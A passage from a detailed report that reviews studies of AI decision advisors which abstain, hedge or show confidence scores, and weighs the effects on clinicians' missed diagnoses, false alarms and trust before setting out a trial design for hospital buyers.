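However, the refusals in this experiment replaced equal numbers of true and false answers, so half of the remaining answers were still false and participants had no reason to believe them more. A good abstention rule removes mostly wrong answers, and users who later learn which suggestions were right might notice that the remaining answers are more often right. The experiment could not test this. It also could not measure reliance, because participants only rated the answers.

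### Users who need the answer for their work

People using a system for their own work may judge a refusal differently from paid participants in an experiment. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) studied an assistant that answers policy questions from a library of World Bank reports. If the reports don't support an answer, AVA displays "I don't know" with a brief reason and suggests other ways to ask the question. More than 2,200 people in 116 countries used it during a trial in 2025, and the researchers interviewed 20 users.

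Most of them welcomed the abstentions. One said that "I don't know" was "half of the answer" because it could reveal a gap in the research. Another found AVA credible because it "does not fabricate". An abstention rule cannot justify that much trust, since some errors will always get past the threshold.

Two interviewees saw the abstentions as a limitation of the system. One said that if they kept happening, "I'm just going to go and use Google." A doctor could likewise turn to a chatbot that answers every question, and then the abstention would not protect anyone.

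How often a system abstains probably affects how many users leave. AVA declined 40 to 70 percent of questions when its library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10 percent after the library grew to more than 4,000. Someone who tried it in May 2025 therefore used a much less helpful assistant than someone who tried it in August.

Several interviewees suggested better wording. One found "I don't know" rude and wanted AVA to ask "do you mean?" Another preferred "I am still learning about this", which sounds friendlier but would be untrue if nobody was updating the system on that subject. A third wanted AVA to ask for details that would narrow the search, such as a year or a government agency, which would be polite without misleading the user.

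One user kept rephrasing questions until AVA answered. This is reasonable when searching a library, where a different word may find the right report. It would be dangerous with a dosing advisor, because the patient's condition is the same however the question is worded.

The interviews can't separate the effect of abstaining from other influences, because AVA also linked its claims to specific pages and several users already trusted the World Bank. Most of the researchers worked at the World Bank. Nearly three quarters of users never returned after their first session, and people who gave up on AVA may have been less willing to be interviewed.

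### Hedging instead of abstaining

An advisor can also hedge its suggestion with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Kim and colleagues tested this wording in 2024 and, according to Nahar and colleagues, found that first-person hedges reduced people's confidence in a language model and their reliance on it. Karnatak and colleagues add that hedging can improve users' accuracy.

A hedge leaves the suggestion on the screen, so it resembles the wildlife message that announced the deferral but still gave the prediction. Participants who saw that message were right about 59 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for those told only that the system had deferred. The comparison is loose, but it suggests hedging when a suggestion is probably right and abstaining when it is little better than a guess. Hedges also need to be based on a calibrated confidence score, because a doctor can't tell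 which answers to check if every one begins with "I'm not sure".

The 2026 refusal experiment suggests that hedging may also make users less satisfied. Nahar and colleagues did not test hedges, but they found that people were more satisfied with responses in which the AI seemed more confident, with an average correlation of 0.56. This doesn't prove that confident wording made people more satisfied, since they may have thought that the better answers sounded more confident.

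### Disclosing limitations in advance

A manufacturer can also explain an advisor's weaknesses before anyone uses it. Ventura and colleagues tested this in October 2025 with 418 people in the UK, who rated an AI system's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each assessment came with a melanoma score, a reliability score and a map of the image areas that influenced the result.

Five groups received different introductions. One group learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the AI's prediction, even though the lesion was the same. This is a failure of behavioural stability, and a manufacturer would show integrity by disclosing it.

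The disclosure had a limited effect. This group rated its trust in individual predictions somewhat differently from people who had seen no examples. Its score on a 30-question scale of trust in the system did not differ reliably after the researchers controlled for participants' general tendency to trust AI and other background differences. People's trust also did not match the system's performance any better as they worked through the 15 cases.

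Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people saw mattered more than the introduction, but their evidence is weaker than it seems. They measured how far each person's trust was from the AI's performance, often on the cases that person had seen. For trust in individual predictions, the choice of cases explained about 31 percent of the variation in this gap, and the introduction explained about 3 percent more. But the gap would differ between sets of cases even if everyone gave the same rating, because the AI did better on some sets than others. In the ratings themselves, the choice of cases explained 6.4 percent of the variation, and the introduction explained a further 5.4 percent.

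A general disclosure can't replace abstention. A doctor who knows that the system can misread blurred pictures still has to notice when a picture is blurred, whereas an abstention warns her about the particular patient.

### Few measurements of integrity, none of benevolence

None of these four studies measured benevolence separately, and only one reported a separate result on integrity.

| Study | Main measurements | Integrity or benevolence measured separately? |
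|---|---|---|
| Bondi and colleagues | Accuracy and agreement with the AI | Neither, and no ratings of trust |
| Nahar and colleagues | Satisfaction, perceived accuracy and one overall score that included warmth and trust | One question on whether refusals in general show integrity |
| Karnatak and colleagues | Use of the system, surveys and interviews | Neither, though some interviewees praised AVA's honesty |
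| Ventura and colleagues | Trust in each prediction and in the system overall | The trust scale covers integrity, but the analysis uses the total score |

Warmth is the closest measure to benevolence, but the refusal experiment combined it into an overall score. The experiment therefore did not test Liao and Sundar's suggestion that users infer a system's intentions from when it offers help. A manufacturer that claims its abstention messages make doctors feel cared for would need its own evidence.

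### Two messages for the same patient

Suppose a patient's next dose of vancomycin is due at 18:00, but the latest kidney test is three days old. The advisor's best suggestion has a 70 percent chance of being right, and the hospital's threshold is 90 percent. The manufacturer could hedge:

> I'm not sure, but 1,000 mg every 12 hours may be suitable.

Kim and colleagues' result suggests that a doctor would rely on this message less than on a plain recommendation. But the dose could still influence her, and the wildlife experiment suggests that it would do so most when she is unsure herself. Based on that experiment's figures, showing a suggestion that is right 70 percent of the time would raise accuracy by about one percentage point, but those figures count every error equally, and a wrong dose can do serious harm. The message also leaves out the fact that the kidney test is old, which is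 the one problem the doctor could fix.

Alternatively, the advisor could abstain and explain what to do:

> The system has not suggested a dose because the dose depends on kidney function and the last kidney test is three days old. Order a new test now. If the result will not be back by 18:00, call the duty pharmacist.

The wildlife experiment gives some support for announcing the abstention and leaving out the dose. However, its participants were mostly laypeople, and the predictions that hurt their performance were no more accurate than chance. The refusal experiment supports giving a reason, at least when abstentions are rare and the goal is user satisfaction. If this message appeared for one patient in five, the explanation might do little to reduce the annoyance.

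The evidence for suggesting a next step comes mostly from what users say they want. AVA's users asked for more guidance, and Karnatak and colleagues cite research by Wester and colleagues in which people found bare refusals more frustrating than ones that explained or redirected. This doesn't show that doctors would order the test, choose a better dose or trust the advisor's other suggestions more. A clinician can still miss a diagnosis after a system abstains, even if the message is clear. To find out whether the wording helps, a hospital could show each message to half of a group of doctors working through the same past cases, and compare the doses they choose.

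## Comparing cautious systems with systems that always answer

When an advisor withholds a suggestion it is unsure about, the doctor can't be misled by it if it is wrong, or helped by it if it is right. Papenmeier, Hienert and colleagues (2023) measured both effects in *Know What Not To Know*. Participants read short descriptions by people who wanted either a laptop or a jacket, and had to choose which one each person had in mind. Twenty of the 30 descriptions were clear and ten were ambiguous, such as "quality is most important to me no matter what brand".

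A simulated advisor suggested the correct product for every clear phrase. On the ambiguous phrases, it gave one group correct suggestions, gave a second group wrong ones and abstained for the third. The results cover the 108 participants who passed the attention checks.

| Advisor's behaviour on ambiguous phrases | Participants' accuracy on those phrases | Rated competence (1 to 7) | Rated trustworthiness (1 to 7) |
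|---|---|---|---|
| Right suggestion | 76% | 5.75 | 5.78 |
| Abstention | 69% | 5.58 | 5.72 |
| Wrong suggestion | 42% | 5.75 | 5.88 |

Participants were significantly less accurate when the system gave wrong suggestions than when it gave right ones or abstained. The 7-point advantage of right suggestions over abstention could be due to chance (p = 0.078). Participants chose between two products, and those who saw wrong suggestions did worse than random guessing, yet 56 percent of them said the suggestions had not influenced them.

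### How often an uncertain suggestion has to be right

These figures give a break-even point for showing uncertain suggestions. If a share *s* of the suggestions on ambiguous phrases is right, participants' average accuracy in percent is

76 × *s* + 42 × (1 − *s*) = 42 + 34 × *s*

With abstention, accuracy is 69 percent. Showing the suggestions is therefore better only if more than about 79 percent of them are right (27 ÷ 34).

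The 79 percent applies to the cases on which the advisor is unsure, where its accuracy can be much lower than it is overall. Suppose an advisor is right on 90 percent of all cases but only 60 percent of the ambiguous ones. If it showed its suggestions on the ambiguous cases, accuracy on them would be about 62 percent, compared with 69 percent if it abstained. That is about 66 more mistakes per 1,000 ambiguous cases.

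The calculation assumes that every error is equally harmful. It also assumes that right and wrong suggestions have the same effect when users see a mixture of both as they did in the experiment, where each participant saw only one kind on the ambiguous phrases. Someone who noticed a few obvious errors might become more sceptical of all the suggestions, which would make the wrong ones less harmful and the right ones less helpful.

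The break-even point is also uncertain because the benefit of right suggestions is uncertain. If the three groups were of equal size, the published spread of the results is compatible with a true benefit of about 0 to 14 points. Showing suggestions could never beat abstention if there were no benefit, while a benefit of 14 points would lower the break-even point to 66 percent (27 ÷ 41). The wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues gave a similar figure of 63 percent, although it compared showing a prediction with showing no message. A buyer can't use either number as a standard for medicine, but can measure the same three accuracies with the hospital's own doctors.

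### Why trust ratings are a poor way to choose

The three groups' ratings of the advisor's trustworthiness, competence and performance did not differ significantly. The group it misled gave it the highest average rating for trustworthiness, but the margin was not statistically significant. Participants never learned which answers were right, and all three groups had received the same good advice on the 20 clear phrases. With about 36 people in each group, the experiment could also have failed to detect a difference of half a point.

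This is encouraging for manufacturers, because an advisor can abstain on a third of cases without seeming less trustworthy. Buyers should be cautious, though, because a survey of users' trust would not have identified the advisor whose suggestions reduced accuracy on ambiguous phrases to 42 percent.

Trust ratings are also only loosely related to what people do. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) asked 300 people to predict which university students would drop out, with a simulated AI that was right on 11 of 15 cases. The trust people reported was only weakly correlated with how often they agreed with the AI.

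Spillner and colleagues also tested having people make their own decision before seeing the system's suggestion. This had reduced over-reliance in earlier studies but increased it in this experiment. A hospital that wants to show suggestions only after doctors have recorded their own view should therefore test that procedure too.

### What clinicians do when an advisor abstains

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test with clinicians, reported in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They recruited 259 clinicians in nine US states, most of them doctors and the rest physician assistants or nurse practitioners. Each worked through nine written cases based on real patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure. For each case, they decided whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease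 (COPD), and whether to give the usual treatment for each condition. A patient could have all three or none.

All the clinicians judged the first three cases without AI. For the other six, an AI system gave a score from 0 to 100 for each condition. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see every score. For the other 134, the system withheld some scores and displayed "the model defers to you" instead. Before starting, these clinicians had to confirm that this message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

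The researchers chose the abstentions by hand. The system had made 135 predictions, three for each of 45 patients, and the researchers used the known diagnoses to pick 28 to withhold, about nine in ten of which were wrong. A real system wouldn't have the diagnoses, so it would withhold many more correct predictions and let some errors through.

The table covers only those 28 predictions. A false positive is a diagnosis or treatment for a condition the patient does not have, and a false negative is a failure to diagnose or treat a condition the patient has.

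| | No AI | Predictions shown | Abstention announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis: accuracy | 66% | 56% | 64% |
| Diagnosis: false positives | 27% | 43% | 21% |
| Diagnosis: false negatives | 39% | 44% | 46% |
| Treatment: accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treatment: false positives | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Treatment: false negatives | 31% | 41% | 42% |

When clinicians saw the mostly wrong predictions, their treatment decisions were significantly less accurate than without AI, with more false positives and more false negatives. When the AI abstained instead, false positives returned to about the level without AI, but false negatives remained significantly higher. The 7-point difference in accuracy between abstention and no AI was not significant. Results for diagnosis were broadly similar, except that clinicians made slightly fewer false-positive diagnoses with abstention than without AI.

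The choice of outcome affects the conclusion. Jabbour and colleagues preregistered diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome, and with abstention, accuracy was within 2 points of its level without AI. A hospital looking only at accuracy would probably conclude that the abstentions did no harm, and would overlook the patients who went without treatment.

All the clinicians did the cases without AI first, which weakens the comparison with no AI. They may have become tired or careless by the later cases, which would make both versions of the advisor look worse. The comparison between the two versions doesn't have this problem, but the paper tests each version against no AI rather than against the other. The difference between 50 and 55 percent treatment accuracy could therefore be due to chance.

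#### Why clinicians missed more

Jabbour and colleagues offer two explanations for the extra false negatives. Clinicians may have taken an abstention to mean that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed that it did not mean this. They may also have paid more attention to the conditions that still had a score, because those came to mind more easily. For example, if the screen shows a score of 85 for pneumonia and none for heart failure, a doctor may settle on pneumonia and stop looking.

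The second explanation would help explain the different result in the wildlife experiment, where announcing an abstention improved accuracy. Those participants answered only one question about each image, so no other prediction could distract them. If the explanation is right, an advisor that covers several conditions should list the ones it has not assessed and remind the doctor to check them. Jabbour and colleagues did not test such a reminder.

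Experience with decision-support tools may also matter. Clinicians who had never used one in their practice missed treatments at a rate 13 points higher with abstention than without AI, compared with 2 points higher for those who had. The study was too small to test this difference, and the clinicians who had used such tools were also older and more often doctors. Still, the result is a reason for hospitals to train new users in what an abstention means.

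#### The effect on all predictions

The 28 withheld predictions were about a fifth of the total. The other 107 were mostly right. On those, treatment accuracy was 77 percent without AI, 81 percent with the advisor that always answered and 83 percent with the one that abstained. Weighting the two sets of predictions by size gives an overall accuracy of about 74 percent without AI, 75 percent with the advisor that always answered and 77 percent with the one that abstained.

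The cautious advisor therefore seems to have helped overall, even though clinicians treated the withheld conditions less accurately than they had without AI. Its advantage over the always-answering advisor is probably exaggerated, because more than half of it comes from the 107 predictions that both groups saw. If that part is due to chance, abstention itself added about 1 percentage point, and the researchers had used the correct answers to choose when the advisor would abstain.

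### When an abstention is worse than no AI

Accuracy gives missed diagnoses and false alarms equal weight. In cases where the AI withheld its prediction, abstention raised the rate of missed diagnoses among patients who had the condition from 39 percent without AI to 46 percent, and lowered the rate of false alarms among patients who did not have it from 27 to 21 percent.

The balance between these two effects depends on prevalence, the share of patients who have the condition. If prevalence is *q*, abstention is worse than no AI when

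7 × *q* × cost of a missed diagnosis > 6 × (1 − *q*) × cost of a false alarm

The table applies this to 1,000 patients for whom the advisor abstains.

| Prevalence | Extra missed diagnoses | False alarms avoided | Abstention is worse if a missed diagnosis costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7 | 54 | 7.7 false alarms |
| 30% | 21 | 42 | 2 false alarms |
| 50% | 35 | 30 | 0.9 false alarms |

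At a prevalence of 50 percent, abstention is worse than no AI even if a missed diagnosis and a false alarm are equally harmful. At 30 percent, it is worse if a missed diagnosis is more than twice as harmful. That condition is easily met in acute respiratory failure, where Jabbour and colleagues point out that failing to treat a patient may be more dangerous than treating one unnecessarily. If a missed diagnosis is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, abstention is worse whenever prevalence is above about 8 percent.

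These results depend on small differences between uncertain estimates. If the true increase in missed diagnoses were 3 points instead of 7, the ratio at 30 percent prevalence would be 4.7 instead of 2. In the treatment figures, both error rates were higher with abstention than without AI, by 11 points for false negatives and 1 point for false positives, so abstention would be worse at any prevalence and however the two types of error are weighted. But the false-positive rates are very imprecise, with 95 percent confidence intervals of 18 to 67 percent without AI and 19 to 68 percent with abstention.

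Abstention looks much better when compared with showing the same predictions. Showing them led to 2 fewer missed diagnoses per 100 patients with the condition, but 22 more false alarms per 100 patients without it. At a prevalence of 30 percent, abstaining is better unless a missed diagnosis is more than about 26 times as harmful as a false alarm. This is unsurprising, since nine in ten of the predictions were wrong. The case for withholding predictions would be much weaker if 70 percent of them were right.

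### Why simulated gains can be too high

Researchers usually estimate the benefit of abstention from past records. They run the AI on cases that doctors decided without it, then apply the abstention rule. When the rule abstains, they count the doctor's original decision as the result, and otherwise they count the AI's. Dvijotham and colleagues evaluated CoDoC this way. The system, published in 2023, learns when to rely on an AI's reading of a medical image and when to leave the case to a clinician.

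The method is cheap and puts no patient at risk, but it assumes that a doctor who sees an abstention decides exactly as she would without the AI. She made her old decision without seeing an abstention, so it can't reflect the effect of one. She might now look harder at the case, take the abstention as a sign that nothing is wrong, or give more weight to the AI's other predictions. She may also have lost some skill after months of accepting suggestions on the easy cases.

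The treatment results show how much difference this could make. Suppose an advisor withholds 200 predictions like those in the clinicians' study. If it always answered, clinicians would make about 100 correct treatment decisions in these cases. A simulation would assume their accuracy without AI, 62 percent, and predict 124 correct decisions when the advisor abstains, a gain of 24. At the 55 percent accuracy observed with abstention, they would make 110, a gain of 10. The difference between 62 and 55 percent may be due to chance, but a simulation could not have detected it either way.

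In the wildlife experiment, by contrast, telling people that the system had abstained made them more accurate than showing no message, so a simulation would have underestimated the benefit. A manufacturer's simulation can rule out a poor abstention rule, but a buyer needs to see how doctors respond before relying on the predicted gain.

### How confident errors mislead doctors

An advisor that always answers avoids misunderstood abstentions, but doctors may follow it when it is wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o.

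The researchers inserted errors into the recommendations that half of the physicians received for three of the six cases. These physicians scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for those given error-free recommendations. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The flawed advice also made the physicians' first choice of diagnosis less accurate. It was right in 76.1 percent of cases, compared with 90.5 percent in the error-free group.

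These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole adjusted loss of 14 points came from the three altered cases, physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. Participants did not have to use the advice. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advisor was worse than having no advisor. It shows only that wrong advice led to worse decisions than right advice. ChatGPT-4o is an old model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers inserted the errors themselves. People using a newer model may see fewer errors but be no better at catching them.

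Good early performance could even make errors harder to catch. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 percent.

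### Answering with a confidence score

A third option is to give a suggestion on every case and show how confident the advisor is, so the doctor still gets the information that an abstention would withhold.

Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, asked 184 people to solve 20 difficult logic puzzles. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's suggestion, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The AI was right on half of the puzzles, compared with 26 percent for people working alone in a pilot study.

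On eight puzzles, the confidence label was accurate, meaning high for a right suggestion or low for a wrong one. On seven, it was misleading, and on the remaining five it was medium. Seeing the AI's suggestion improved participants' accuracy by 20 percentage points when the label was accurate and by only 2 points when it was misleading.

Misleading confidence labels made people's decisions worse. People were more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion if it was labelled high-confidence, and they tended to keep their own wrong answer when a right suggestion was labelled low-confidence. A low-confidence label therefore works partly like an abstention, because people discount the suggestion even when it is right.

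Fregosi and colleagues call a confidence label "calibrated" if it is high for a right suggestion and low for a wrong one, which is a much stricter standard than usual. A well-calibrated advisor gets ten of every 100 suggestions wrong at 90 percent confidence, but those ten would be miscalibrated under the experiment's definition. No real advisor can be highly confident only when it is right, so the 20-point gain is closer to an ideal than to what a well-calibrated product would achieve. Participants also all saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences in difficulty may explain part of the result.

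Users were not good at telling useful scores from misleading ones. On a four-point scale, they rated the AI's help at 2.21 when the label fitted and 2.09 when it didn't. The level of confidence made a bigger difference, with ratings of 2.48 for high confidence and 1.87 for low. A manufacturer that wanted to please users would therefore have a reason to raise its confidence scores.

There is some evidence that confidence scores help doctors too. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, averaged across three language models from different families. These physicians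 scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the benefit may be small. Because the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the rating together, the trial can't separate the effects of the two. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so there were far more errors for the ratings to flag than there would be in a good product.

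Neither experiment included an advisor that abstained, so they do not show whether a low score protects users as well as hiding the suggestion does.

### Users with different levels of expertise

An advisor's abstentions may also affect how users treat the advice it does give. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) had people make personal finance decisions with an AI that either advised on every decision or abstained on some. The abstentions were random and the advice was always right, so any difference came from how people reacted to the abstentions, not from better advice.

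People who considered themselves experts accepted more of the advice from the AI that sometimes abstained, while others tended to accept less. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to the effort of comparing each suggestion with one's own judgement. Experts who received advice on every decision accepted less of it over time, and abstentions seemed to give them a rest. Abstentions didn't give people with little confidence in their own judgement the same rest, because they still had to make a decision they found hard.

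Accepting more advice was always an improvement in this experiment because the advice was never wrong. A real advisor makes errors, and a more receptive expert may also accept more of its errors. The participants rated their own expertise and may have had no professional training. Even so, a hospital should not assume that a design that suits its consultants will also suit its trainees.

### Choosing a design

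The designs below can be combined. For example, an advisor might show a confidence score on most cases and abstain on those where its suggestions are little better than guesses.

| Design | Conditions that favour it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers, without a confidence score | Even its uncertain suggestions are usually right, and users can easily detect and reverse an error | Doctors follow confident errors |
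| Always answers, with a confidence score | The scores distinguish right from wrong suggestions among the hospital's own patients, and doctors have time to consider them | Doctors reject right suggestions with low scores and accept wrong ones with high scores |
| Abstains and says so | Its uncertain suggestions are often wrong, and a competent doctor who understands abstentions takes over | Doctors treat an abstention as an all-clear |
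| Abstains and asks for missing information | The doctor can get the information before the decision is due | The request delays treatment or leads to unnecessary tests |
| No advisor for this decision | Doctors do better alone, after allowing for the harm done by each kind of error | Doctors lose help on cases the advisor handles well |

Based on the clinicians' study, a hospital that cared only about overall treatment accuracy would choose the cautious advisor, but one most worried about missed treatments might hesitate. That hospital could keep the advisor but add an explicit reminder to assess each withheld condition, then test whether the reminder reduced missed treatments.

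### The trial a buyer should run

A hospital can choose between designs by having its own doctors judge past cases with each one. *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol for Qazi and colleagues' first trial, is a useful model because it randomly assigns participants to parallel groups and uses graders who do not know which group an answer came from. The hospital would need three groups, one with an advisor that always answers, one with the same advisor showing confidence scores, and one with the same advisor announcing when it abstains.

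Every doctor should also judge some cases without AI, half of them before using the advisor and half afterwards. This would show whether fatigue or practice affects the results, which the clinicians' study could not show. Each case should appear in every group and under the no-AI condition, but no doctor should see the same case twice.

The advisor should make its own predictions and abstentions, at the threshold the hospital intends to use. If the manufacturer picks the abstentions using the known diagnoses, the hospital will learn how doctors respond to an ideal rule but little about the product. The trial should include both cases the advisor answers and cases it declines, because abstentions could affect how doctors handle either kind. If declined cases are rare, the hospital can include extra ones and weight the results to reflect their normal proportion.

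For each group, the hospital should record missed diagnoses, false alarms, the treatments chosen and the time taken. Before anyone sees the results, its clinicians should agree on how much worse a missed diagnosis is than a false alarm. Suppose they decide it is ten times worse, and that abstention leads to 12 more missed diagnoses and 40 fewer false alarms per 1,000 patients than confidence scores do. Abstention leads to 28 fewer errors in total, but its extra missed diagnoses are as bad as 120 false alarms, so the hospital should prefer the confidence scores.

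The trial has to be fairly large to detect differences like those in the clinicians' study. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in missed diagnoses from 39 to 46 percent, it would need about 780 judgements per group on patients who have the condition, and more if each doctor contributes several. A single hospital might manage 35 doctors per group, each judging five such patients. These 175 judgements per group would be enough to detect a difference of about 15 percentage points. Several hospitals could pool their results, or a buyer could agree to purchase the system only if the manufacturer pays for a large enough trial, run by independent researchers.
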